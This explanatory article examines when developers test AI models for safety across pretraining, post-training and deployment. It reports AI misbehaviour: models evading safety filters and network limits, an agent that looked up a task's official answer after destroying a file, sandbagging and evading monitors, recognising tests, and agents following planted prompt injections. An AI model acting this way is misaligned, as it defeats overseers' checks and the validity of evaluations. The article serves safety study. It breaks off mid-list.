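# When to check AI models for safety: evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability during development

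## The stages of building a model and the kinds of check

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into chat assistants and, increasingly, into agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using a browser, a command line or other software. A model can learn skills that its developers don't want it to use, such as breaking into computer networks, and bad habits, such as getting around restrictions to finish a task. Developers therefore check their models for safety, which they can do at almost any point from the first plans to months after release. People in the field disagree about which points matter most.

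The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into data collection, pretraining, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and later monitoring and updates. In practice these stages overlap. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what companies disclose about pretraining, acknowledges that developers also name and divide them differently. K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a convenient case to follow. Most leading developers keep the details of training private, but the K2 Team documented the whole process in *K2-Horizon* (2026) and released the data, the code and 380 copies of the models saved along the way.

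### From a plan to a base model

At the start, the developer has a plan, data and any smaller models it has already trained. Pretraining uses most of the computing power, so the K2 Team used small experiments to make its main choices beforehand. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) across models of several sizes, and chose its mixture of web text, code and mathematics by predicting how a full-scale model trained on it would score.

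Safety reviewers can work with the same materials. They can read the plan, search the data for documents that contain dangerous knowledge and remove them, and test the small models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers look for early warning signs in models from previous runs and in experimental models built on the way to the new one, then try to forecast what the planned run will produce. The new model does not exist yet at this point, and developers can still change nearly everything, including its size and whether to train it at all.

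In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. This stage takes leading developers weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but continues whatever text it gets instead of behaving like an assistant.

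Developers can examine a model before training ends. They regularly save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, each of which is a working model that they can run, test, inspect or train further. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, saves one at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 for a single model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Commercial developers also test checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its tests, states that the company generally evaluates several "snapshots" during training, then judges the model by both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a finished model, though. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints performed worse than models that had completed a full training schedule on the same amount of data.

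During the run, a developer can pause, adjust the training method or change the data it has not yet used. The K2 Team, for example, switched to an updated data mixture for the second phase of its largest run. To change the effect of data the model has already trained on, the developer must return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there, or try to correct the result in later training.

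Many developers now add a phase called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. K2-Horizon's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion more tokens and kept the objective of predicting text, but the material was more carefully chosen: long documents, reasoning, code and records of agents at work. Testing "the pretrained model" can therefore mean different things at different companies, because one company's checkpoint may have been trained on thousands of examples of tool use at a stage when another's has been trained on hardly any.

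### From a base model to a product

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The K2 Team used RL to train five separate versions of its largest model, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including abstaining when appropriate). It then combined their weights into one model, which took a few minutes. Tests on the merged model revealed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar response formats, and the team did a last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations to address them. The training runs in this stage took 13.3 days in all.

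At this stage the model is an assistant, or an agent with tools, and a developer can change its behaviour in days by altering the examples, the tasks or the grader. Developers typically alternate testing and training until the model meets its specification. Merging makes checks slightly harder to plan, because the combined model does not exist until the end and tests on the five specialist models do not cover it.

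Developers then build a system around the model. They may add a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, connections to other software, and code that lets the model plan and act. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system built from several models, a chat interface and web access. Changing a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can fix a problem much faster than another round of training.

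Often the developer's own staff use the model first. Such use inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that outsiders know little about it, but two recent accounts give some idea. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, that can block internal use. The company also encrypts checkpoints and monitors everything the model does internally, including its written reasoning. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and caught occasional attempts by the model to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to reach a service illegitimately. Anthropic puts these at fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and judges that the model was trying to finish the user's task. At one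 case in 10,000, a test of a few hundred ordinary tasks would most likely have found nothing. Internal use generates enough responses to reveal such rare behaviour while the company can still retrain the model, restrict it or hold it back, but by then the model is already working on real systems.

What a developer can do after release depends on how the model is released. If users reach it through the company's servers, the company can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily. K2-Horizon's weights are public, and the K2 Team describes its safety check at the end of its account of development. The team tested the largest model on 40 agent tasks with indirect prompt injection, in which harmful instructions are planted in a web page, file or tool output that the agent would read,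 and 25 of the outcomes counted as harmful. The team therefore recommends human approval for consequential actions and tight limits on file access and running code, but because the weights are public, it is up to whoever runs the model to apply these measures.

A product can also change after release. Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons to go on testing: users find applications and prompts that no one foresaw, and developers change the model. The changelogs in recent system cards give examples of developers' changes. Anthropic altered one of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after publishing the card, so that it now hands over to another model. OpenAI (2026) released GPT‑6 Astra on September 3 and by September 29 had added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on it. The September tests of Astra in other settings may or may not apply to an always-on agent.

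### Three kinds of check

A safety evaluation is a fixed test that measures a model's capability (what it is able to do), its propensity (what it tends to do when it has the choice), or whether a safeguard holds. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, tests capability with 89 tasks at a live command line, and a program checks at the end of each task whether the model has succeeded. The largest K2-Horizon model attempted each task eight times and passed 500 of the 712 attempts, or 70.2%. A test for dangerous skills, such as exploiting a flaw in software, can take the same form.

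Even a simple score like this needs checking. The K2 Team had another model read the records of all 500 passes, and it flagged 24 in which the agent had exploited something in the test environment. In one, the agent accidentally destroyed the file it was supposed to recover, so it looked up the task's official solution on the internet. Counting the 24 as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

Propensity tests measure how often a model misbehaves when given the opportunity. OpenAI ran GPT‑6 Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and monitors raised roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as they had for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol.

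In red-teaming, people or other models keep trying different things until the system fails, rather than working through a fixed list of questions. In one automated method, PAIR, a model rewords a forbidden request and tests each version on a stand-in for the target system until one gets an answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a case where PAIR turned a question about deceiving a doctor to obtain amphetamines into one about a character in a story. The automatic grader scored the answer as highly harmful even though it was of little practical use to an abuser, so somebody has to read the apparent successes.

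The K2 Team also calls its chat safety test red-teaming, but it gave every model the same prepared prompts, once each. This makes comparison between models fair, but no attacker could learn from a refusal and try again, so the team warns that its scores are probably optimistic. Red-teaming can also supply prompts for fixed tests, as when OpenAI reruns jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier red-teaming on new models.

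In an interpretability check, researchers examine the long lists of numbers that pass through a model's layers as it works, and try to read from them what the model is representing. For example, they can record this activity during tests and during ordinary use, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, whether or not the model ever mentions the difference. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though the effect on behaviour had so far been modest. Researchers can also alter the activity. With the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the representations linked to recognising a test and ran behavioural audits under those conditions.

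### Getting a model to show what it can do

A low score on a capability test can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the use of better prompts, tools or some extra training to rule out the second explanation. Raw pretrained models need it most. Given a question, one may continue with more questions, because many pages of text list questions one after another. Unless the tester shows the model worked examples or briefly trains it to answer, the score mostly reflects how readily it follows a question with an answer.

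K2-Horizon shows how large the effect can be even for a model that has already seen agent records. The team ran the command-line test at three points in the largest model's training:

| Checkpoint | Tasks passed | Responses rejected for format, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| End of mid-training | 37.8% | 1.49 |
| After RL and merging | 46.1% | 3.26 |
| Released model | 70.2% | 0.11 |

The test software accepts commands only in one exact format and sends back anything it cannot parse. RL improved the pass rate even though it made the formatting worse and included no tasks like these. Fine-tuning on examples from the same test software then fixed the formatting almost completely. It also taught the model to wait when the terminal stalled, where earlier checkpoints had tended to interrupt or resend commands. The final gain of 24 points must come partly from better agent skill and partly from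 familiarity with the software, but *K2-Horizon* does not separate the two. A tester who had only the middle checkpoint could not easily have known how much ability the formatting errors were still hiding.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company drew 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, some from two partly trained checkpoints, and had another model grade them for refusals, deliberate errors and lack of effort. Such a check can fail, since OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra could underperform and evade monitoring undetected when testers pushed it to do so.

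### Testing with and without safeguards

Refusals cause a similar difficulty. When a well-trained assistant declines to help with a cyberattack, testers cannot tell whether it could have helped, so developers also test versions without the safeguards. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only". In a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version fell well short of the necessary ability, and the fully trained version refused the tasks. Anthropic needed the first result to judge the model's ability and the second to confirm that the product refuses, which will matter once a successor has the ability.

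FAR.AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT‑4o and o1. Both scored between 70% and 75% on questions that measure hazardous chemistry knowledge without asking for anything harmful. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT‑4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Two models with about the same knowledge therefore posed quite different risks to anyone relying on their refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* also found that companies of that period often published only one of the two kinds of result.

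A refusal rate is easier to interpret alongside the model's capability results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT‑6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The safeguard has clearly improved, but how much the remaining 8.5% matters depends on what the model can do when it complies, and OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

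Testing a model "without safeguards" is a matter of degree, because developers add safeguards at different stages. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists data filtering and post-training as measures in the model itself, and monitoring and access control as measures around it. A tester can quickly switch off a monitor, but removing trained refusals requires a separate version of the model, and knowledge that the developer filtered out before pretraining cannot simply be switched back on. A raw pretrained checkpoint may have no refusal training, but it is also the kind of model whose capabilities are hardest to elicit.

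The stage of development therefore limits which checks are possible. Red-teaming requires a model, so it cannot begin at the planning stage, and testing attacks on an agent requires a working agent. Researchers can train a probe on an early checkpoint, but what it detects may not hold for the finished model. The complete system, with its tools and filters, is closest to what the public will use, but by then the developer has spent most of the money and early choices are expensive to change. For each check, developers need to know at which stage it is most informative and at which they can still act on the result.

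## Three views on when to check

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this Collingridge's dilemma.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, find the same trade-off in tests of AI. Early tests can shape development more deeply, but later tests give fuller and more reliable information. Suppose a developer is worried that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Before pretraining, the developer can remove any document from the training data, but it has to guess which documents matter and what the model would do with them. Once the model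 is finished, testers can ask it for help with a weapon and see how good the help is, but removing documents then means retraining it from the start.

The dilemma is somewhat milder for AI models than for technologies such as roads or power stations. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers can update software after release, at some cost. That helps mainly when the developer runs the model on its own servers and has not published the weights. Models also come in series, so even a test that comes late for a finished model is early for its successor.

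People who accept the trade-off still draw different conclusions from it. Some want developers to build safety in from the start, some want them to concentrate on the finished model, and others want a review at every stage. Hardly anyone thinks a single check is enough. The three groups disagree mostly about where to put the most effort and which result should settle a decision.

### Building safety in from the start

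Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind want evaluation to begin when a developer starts planning a system, so that ethical and social considerations can influence the design rather than be added afterwards. They say testers can examine the training data and a small, raw pretrained model early on. They want the results to inform decisions such as whether a dataset is fit to use or whether a training run should continue. In 2023 the group complained that developers often improvised evaluations and ran them too late to prevent foreseeable harm. It also borrowed a rule from safety engineering that a hazard usually costs more to fix the later engineers find it.

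Researchers who work on "safety pretraining" make a more technical version of the argument. Post-training starts with a model that has already learned from its pretraining text, including any material on weapons, fraud or manipulation. Teaching the model to refuse may leave this knowledge in place and only change when the model shows it. Someone who finds a way past the refusals, or who retrains published weights, could then recover the original ability. Supporters of safety pretraining therefore filter, rewrite or label harmful text before the model learns from it, though how much better this works than a later fix has to be tested by experiment.

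The argument is most persuasive for faults that come from the data or the basic design, because those choices become the hardest to revisit. It is less persuasive for faults that post-training introduces, such as a habit of exploiting a badly designed grader. Checking the pretraining data, however carefully, would not reveal the grader's flaw, although someone could still inspect the grader before using it.

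Early evaluation can also extend beyond the model. Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on society. They stress that these are not steps in a sequence. Before a product exists, researchers can study the psychological mechanisms involved in using one and the economic impact of comparable technologies. This partly answers the objection that early reviewers have nothing to look at, though researchers will learn more from such studies about a whole class of systems than about one model.

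The same group acknowledges that early checks can miss risks. Small versions of a model give some indication of its risks, but some risks may appear or become noticeable only at a larger size. A general-purpose model is especially difficult to check because its developer doesn't know who will use it or for what. One workaround is to imagine uses, starting with the most dangerous, and trace the steps a user would take. The researchers say this can't replace evaluating the uses people actually find. They therefore want testing at several points, including after release, with early checks added to later ones rather than replacing them.

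### Judging the finished model

Earlier copies of a model can differ greatly from the version about to be released. The largest K2-Horizon model's pass rate on command-line tasks, for example, nearly doubled between the end of mid-training and release, so the earlier score badly understated what the released model could do. Early tests can also overstate a model's risks, if later training corrects alarming behaviour. On this view, a developer that puts most of its effort into testing early copies risks learning a lot about models that nobody will use.

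*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI in the United States, retells the story of Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used widely against strep infections. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent 633 crates around the country. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The established drug's record couldn't show whether the new liquid was safe, and only a toxicity test of the liquid itself could have done so. Massengill did test the finished product, but for the wrong things, so testing at the end of development isn't enough to make a test good.

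Another, more practical argument is that good evaluators are scarce. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors under-developed. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wrote that auditors need experience with the most advanced models, enough access to test under realistic conditions, and adequate resources and time. They also warned that shallow audits could give false assurance. If only a few teams meet this standard, testing checkpoints leaves them less time to test the release candidate.

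How often a developer tests also affects which tests it can run. The most realistic evaluations, such as long studies of how people use a system in a particular place, are slow and expensive. Automated tests are quick and cheap, but Weidinger and colleagues caution that they can't capture the full complexity of real-world harm. A company that tests every checkpoint will probably rely on automated tests for most of them, while one that concentrates its testing at the end can run fewer, more thorough evaluations.

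Meta comes close to this position in one sentence of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta writes that it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training". The framework is now in its second version, and Meta (2025) used the same wording in the first.

The framework also shows why testers need to know how a model will be released. For internal use and continued development, Meta assesses the cyber capabilities of the base model. If the model will go into a Meta product, or outside programmers will reach it through the company's servers, testers add tools and software that help it act as an agent. If Meta plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, testers also fine-tune it to find out how much more capable an outsider could make it.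 Testers who assumed the wrong release plan would evaluate a different system from the one people will use, however careful their work.

Meta starts assessing risks when it plans a model, though. It picks a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and uses them to anticipate risks. It then tracks the new model against this class throughout development and runs more tests if it sees signs of a relevant skill. Once a model is reasonably good at coding, for example, Meta would typically examine whether it poses a cybersecurity risk. In the 2025 version, Meta described an initial set of evaluations on a "first checkpoint". If capabilities were not yet high enough to matter, it said it would continue training and watch how they developed. The late tests repeat earlier ones, and the final assessment before deployment takes account of results from the whole of training.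 Meta's practice therefore supports the claim that early results need confirming on a nearly finished model, but it offers little support for leaving the testing until then.

The word "typically" also leaves Meta room to skip the repeat. Such loose wording is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety rules of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company could test more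 or less carefully than its framework requires.

If developers check mainly the finished model, a serious finding may leave them with a choice between a quick fix, a long delay and abandoning the model. By then, staff may already have been using it for some time. An accurate result is also less likely to change anything when a release date is close and the company has promised the model to customers.

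### Reviewing at every stage

Shevlane and colleagues start from the decisions a developer has to make: whether to begin a training run, whether to continue it, whether and how to release the model, and how widely to make it available after that. The best available evidence is different for each decision. Before the run, the developer has only weaker models and forecasts. During the run, it has checkpoints, which the group suggests testing for extreme risks at regular intervals. Before release, the developer's staff and outside auditors can test the model, and after release, the developer can observe how real users behave.

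The risk also changes, because a model may gain a dangerous ability midway through training, and release greatly increases its contact with the outside world. The group therefore recommends releasing in steps, starting on a small scale and expanding as evidence of safety builds up. It also suggests that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period before release, including a minimum period of access for outsiders.

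These checks help only if a bad result can change the plan. Shevlane and colleagues say that sufficiently worrying results should lead a developer to delay a planned run or pause one in progress. The developer could then investigate the cause, change the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. They also advise companies to have other useful work ready for their chips in case a run stops, and to avoid firm promises to investors or customers about when a particular model will arrive. This partly addresses the problem of release-day pressure, since a company that has planned for interruptions has less to lose from one.

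Anderljung and colleagues give another reason to test partway through training. During a long run, a dangerous ability could emerge and grow stronger, or spread beyond the developer, before anyone has looked for it. They want assessments during training and immediately after it. Once the model is in use, they suggest a lighter risk assessment at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and before any large update, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

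*Certified Safe* turns the idea into a legal procedure, based largely on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A company would need the regulator's permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Its application would include a timetable, an estimate of how the model's capabilities will progress, and safety and security measures that the regulator can verify. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to meet each one, which it would run after training. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use, some of which would continue after release.

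In this scheme, checkpoint tests are also a way to check the developer's estimates. A large gap between the expected score and the actual one is a warning that the developer understands the training run less well than it thought. This is true even if the checkpoint's score is a poor guide to the finished model, so this use of early testing avoids one of the main objections to it.

Developers have supported staged testing for years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that three companies' policies typically called for evaluation during training, before deployment and after it. METR also argues that release is not the only important threshold, because a model can do harm before then. More recently, Meta has said that it built protections into its Muse Spark model "at every stage", starting with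 filtering the training data. Anthropic's tests of several snapshots of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's evaluation that can block internal use of GPT‑6 Astra follow the same general pattern.

Reviews at every stage need not be equally demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body that leading developers support, lists three things that can affect when to test: the category of risk, how much larger the new model will be than earlier ones, and whether the developer can reverse the deployment. It also discusses how to identify the training runs that deserve more extensive evaluation. A much larger model whose weights the company intends to publish would deserve earlier and heavier testing than a small update to a model on the company's own servers. Varying the testing in this way reduces the work, but somebody has to judge in advance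 which runs are risky, and that judgement is itself an early and uncertain check.

Supporters of staged review admit it is hard to do well. Shevlane and colleagues call their scheme ambitious and accept that no set of tests before release can fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complicated world. *Certified Safe* lists five obstacles to its proposal. A company might use a model without permission, perhaps internally. The regulator might struggle to write a complete list of requirements, and the company might struggle to design experiments that reliably demonstrate each one. A threshold based on computing power might cover safe models, and the whole process could slow innovation. More frequent tests also give developers more opportunities to train models to pass them, so Weidinger and colleagues want to keep the final assurance tests away from the people who build the model.

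### An expert survey from 2023

An early survey suggests that the three approaches are compatible. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts replied, about half of them from these companies and most of the others from universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations. The respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

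Anderljung and colleagues cited the results when arguing for regulation. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% that they should do so before training. In a group of 51, that is a difference of two people. Average scores for these and related statements show where enthusiasm was weaker:

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
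| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Keep testing for dangerous capabilities after deployment | 1.7 |
| Assess risks before training | 1.6 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.6 |
| Treat significant updates much like new models | 1.1 |
| Treat internal use much like outside use | 1.0 |

Most respondents evidently saw no conflict between checking early and checking late. They were less keen on repeating the full assessment for an update or doing one before staff use a model, though thorough staged review would require both. The 50 statements did not include testing during training, but it appears in the list of practices respondents said were missing.

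The survey doesn't show which check matters most. Respondents rated each statement separately, so nobody had to choose between an early check and a late one or say how to divide a limited budget. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement, and they didn't ask people for their reasons. They also chose experts with a record in AI safety and governance, who were likely to favour more checks of any kind.

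The answers also date from a time when companies' safety practices were less developed. In 2023, the researchers could find no public information about companies assessing risks before training. Meta now publishes a procedure for anticipating a model's risks at the planning stage, so at least one large developer has publicly adopted part of what the respondents asked for.

### What remains in dispute

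If time, money and expert testers were unlimited, a developer could follow all three approaches at once. They are limited, and how best to spend them depends on six questions:

- **What can people usefully review before a model exists?** Early review is worth little if plans, data and small models reveal hardly anything about the risks of the full-sized one.
- **How much more does a fault cost when testers find it late?** If the difference is small, a developer can afford to wait for better information.
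- **Do early results hold for the finished model?** This applies to readings of a model's internal activity as well as to tests of its behaviour.
- **Do faults become harder to remove after pretraining?** If later training only hides them, a good result on the finished model may be misleading.
- **Does repeated checking weaken the check?** Developers may end up improving the score without improving the model, or the model may learn to recognise the test.
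- **Can a model cause serious harm before release?** If it can, even a perfect test of the release candidate may come too late.

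## What can be reviewed before a model exists

Engineers in older industries do much of their safety work on paper. In a design review, specialists examine a product's requirements, drawings and calculations before anyone builds it. Aviation has one of the most formal processes. Engineers start with what the whole aircraft must do, divide that into requirements for each system, such as the landing gear, and keep dividing until each requirement belongs to one piece of hardware or software. They design and build the pieces, then work back up, testing each piece, each system and finally the whole aircraft against its requirements. Engineers call this the V-cycle because the two halves form a V on a diagram.

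The process depends on traceability. For every requirement, engineers record which part implements it and which test, calculation or inspection verifies it. Reviewers can follow this record in both directions to find requirements that somebody forgot to implement and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something unexpected.

Tests still matter, but they confirm work engineers have already done. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare aircraft with AI from the standpoint of safety engineering. They say an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

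### Brakes and honesty

Suppose a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, the car travels about 8 metres in that time and has 62 left to stop in. The deceleration it needs is the square of its speed divided by twice that distance, or about 6.3 metres per second squared. For a 1,500 kg car, that takes a total braking force of roughly 9,400 newtons. Before the brakes are built, engineers can calculate from the pistons, the fluid pressure and the friction of the pads whether a proposed design will produce that force. A track test later confirms the calculation, and a car that stops in time from 80 and from 100 km/h will also do so from 90.

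To require that an AI assistant not deceive its user, the developers would first have to define deception. An assistant playing a villain in a story makes false statements without deceiving anyone. An assistant can also mislead people with true statements if it mentions only the tests its code passed.

Even if reviewers agreed on a definition of honesty, they would find no part of a language model's design that implements it. The design sets out how many layers the model has, how they connect and what kind of calculation each performs. The same layers could make up an honest model or a deceptive one, depending on the values of the weights, which no engineer chooses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the objective, which is the score that training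 is meant to improve. Training then adjusts billions of weights in small steps to raise that score. The result may be honesty, if honest answers score best, or a habit of telling graders what they like to hear. Nobody has a formula for predicting which it will be from the data, objective and architecture.

A reviewer can learn a good deal about what ordinary software will do by reading its code, because a compiler translates the programmer's instructions for the machine. With a neural network, the whole training process influences the output, from the data to the specialised hardware, according to a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, quoted in Aviation Today (2021). A reviewer who reads the training code therefore learns more about how the model will be trained than about what it will learn. Some researchers are trying to build models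 whose parts are easier to interpret, which might eventually let reviewers trace some behaviours to a specific part.

### What reviewers can examine before training

A developer preparing a training run has already collected or planned most of what will shape the model's behaviour, so reviewers can examine these inputs even though they can't yet observe the behaviour itself.

The largest item is the training data. Reviewers can check where it came from, whether the developer may use it, and whether it contains material such as instructions for making weapons. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15.1 trillion tokens used for the largest K2-Horizon model, so reviewers have to rely on automatic filters and samples. If they read 10,000 documents chosen at random and find nothing dangerous, they can be about 95%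 confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 documents are dangerous. In a collection of 10 billion documents, that could still leave nearly 3 million dangerous ones. Feakins and colleagues accept that the scale of pretraining data makes it impossible to design out dangerous chemical and biological knowledge completely. A data review can show that a developer removed certain material, but it can't rule out that the model will piece the same knowledge together from what remains.

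The graders used in reinforcement learning (RL) are easier to examine because reviewers can run them in advance. Suppose a grader marks a coding task as complete when a set of tests passes. A reviewer can submit a correct solution, a wrong one, and one that cheats by deleting the tests, and see which score well. An older model can look for further loopholes. The K2 Team had a model look for cheating in the records of its command-line test, and a developer could use the same method on a grader before training a new model with it. Such a review finds actual faults with little effort. It can't rule out remaining loopholes, since the new model may be better at finding them than anyone who looked. It also can't show whether a model that learns to cheat on one task will cheat elsewhere.

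Reviewers can also read the RL tasks and look for ones that nobody could finish honestly, that teach skills the developer would rather the model not have, or that require an agent to break a rule to get full marks. If no task rewards the model for admitting failure or stopping to ask permission, the developer has little reason to expect it to do either. Finding such tasks is weaker evidence that it will, because a model may learn to ask permission in training but not do so when customers use it. Developers often write tasks and graders during pretraining, so this review may come later than the others, but it doesn't need the new model.

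The planned amount of computing is the simplest thing to check. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights that uses all of them for each of 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A reviewer can use that figure to check whether the run will be larger than any the developer has done before and whether it passes a legal threshold like the one in *Certified Safe*. The reviewer can learn very little from it about which skills the model will have, because the same number of operations could go into learning poetry or computer intrusion. Better data or methods can also produce a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

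Developers can forecast a new model's performance from its planned size and the results of smaller models. A forecast is most useful when the developer writes it down before training, with a range and a plan for what to do if a checkpoint falls outside it. The K2 Team forecast scores on known tests. A forecast can't cover a dangerous skill that nobody thought to measure, and some abilities may improve suddenly as models grow.

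Developers can test containment, the set of measures that keep a model and its weights where they want them, before the model exists. A requirement such as "the training machines can connect only to these addresses" corresponds to a setting on a specific piece of equipment, and a security team can try to get around it before the model arrives. Reviewers can also check who may copy a checkpoint, who can stop a run, and whether monitoring works when an older model misbehaves on purpose. These tests show how the barriers hold up against the people and models that attacked them, but a more capable model might find a way through that all of them missed.

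### EASA's W-shaped process

Aviation regulators have faced the problem of learned behaviour in much smaller systems than chatbots, such as neural networks that spot other aircraft in camera images. EASA traces its approach to a 2020 joint project that adapted the V-cycle to machine learning by adding a second V for the training process. The resulting W-shaped process is part of what the agency calls learning assurance, which is planned work to gain confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and works on new data.

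EASA (2021) names the stages, which the table applies to a detector of other aircraft:

| Stage | Work on the detector |
|---|---|
| System requirements and design | Decide how early the aircraft must notice other traffic |
| Requirements for the learned component | Set detection and false-alarm rates, and the conditions in which they apply |
| Data management | Collect and label images, and divide them into separate sets |
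| Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success |
| Model training | Train the network |
| Learning process verification | Check the trained network's performance |
| Model implementation | Convert it to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check the converted version and connect it to the other equipment |
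| Independent data and learning verification | Check separately that the data and training were sound |
| Requirements verification | Compare the component, then the whole system, with the requirements |

In the second stage, developers have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component must work. These include sensor conditions, for which EASA's concept paper of March 2024 lists brightness, contrast and camera blur from vibration as examples. Developers may set narrower limits for the component than for the aircraft, for instance by excluding some weather. They then write requirements for the data, which must represent the whole domain, have a known origin and be labelled accurately enough. The training and test sets must also be suitably independent. A reviewer can therefore notice before training that the data for a detector meant to work at dusk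 includes hardly any pictures taken at dusk.

Requirements for a trained model can still be traced, but through its data. A reviewer can trace the requirement to recognise a small aircraft against cloud to images of that scene, and later to a test result on different images, even though no engineer can point to the weights responsible. This link is weaker than the one between a stopping distance and a brake, because good examples make the right behaviour likely but don't guarantee it. The first four stages need no trained model. All the direct evidence that the detector works comes from the later stages, and developers may have to repeat parts of the cycle several times.

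EASA doesn't treat the process as enough for the most critical equipment. In the 2024 paper, it said it would at first accept no learned component at its two highest levels of criticality, even if developers had trained the component on labelled examples. For networks that learn from unlabelled data, it would start at a much lower level. It also asked for separate measures against the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain the network.

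### AMLAS

The University of York's method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), follows a similar path but has a different product. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as guidance for building a written argument about a learned component alongside the component itself. Take a network that finds pedestrians for a self-driving car. The work has six stages:

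1. Engineers describe the car, its surroundings and the network's role, and take the network's safety requirements from an analysis of what could go wrong with the car.
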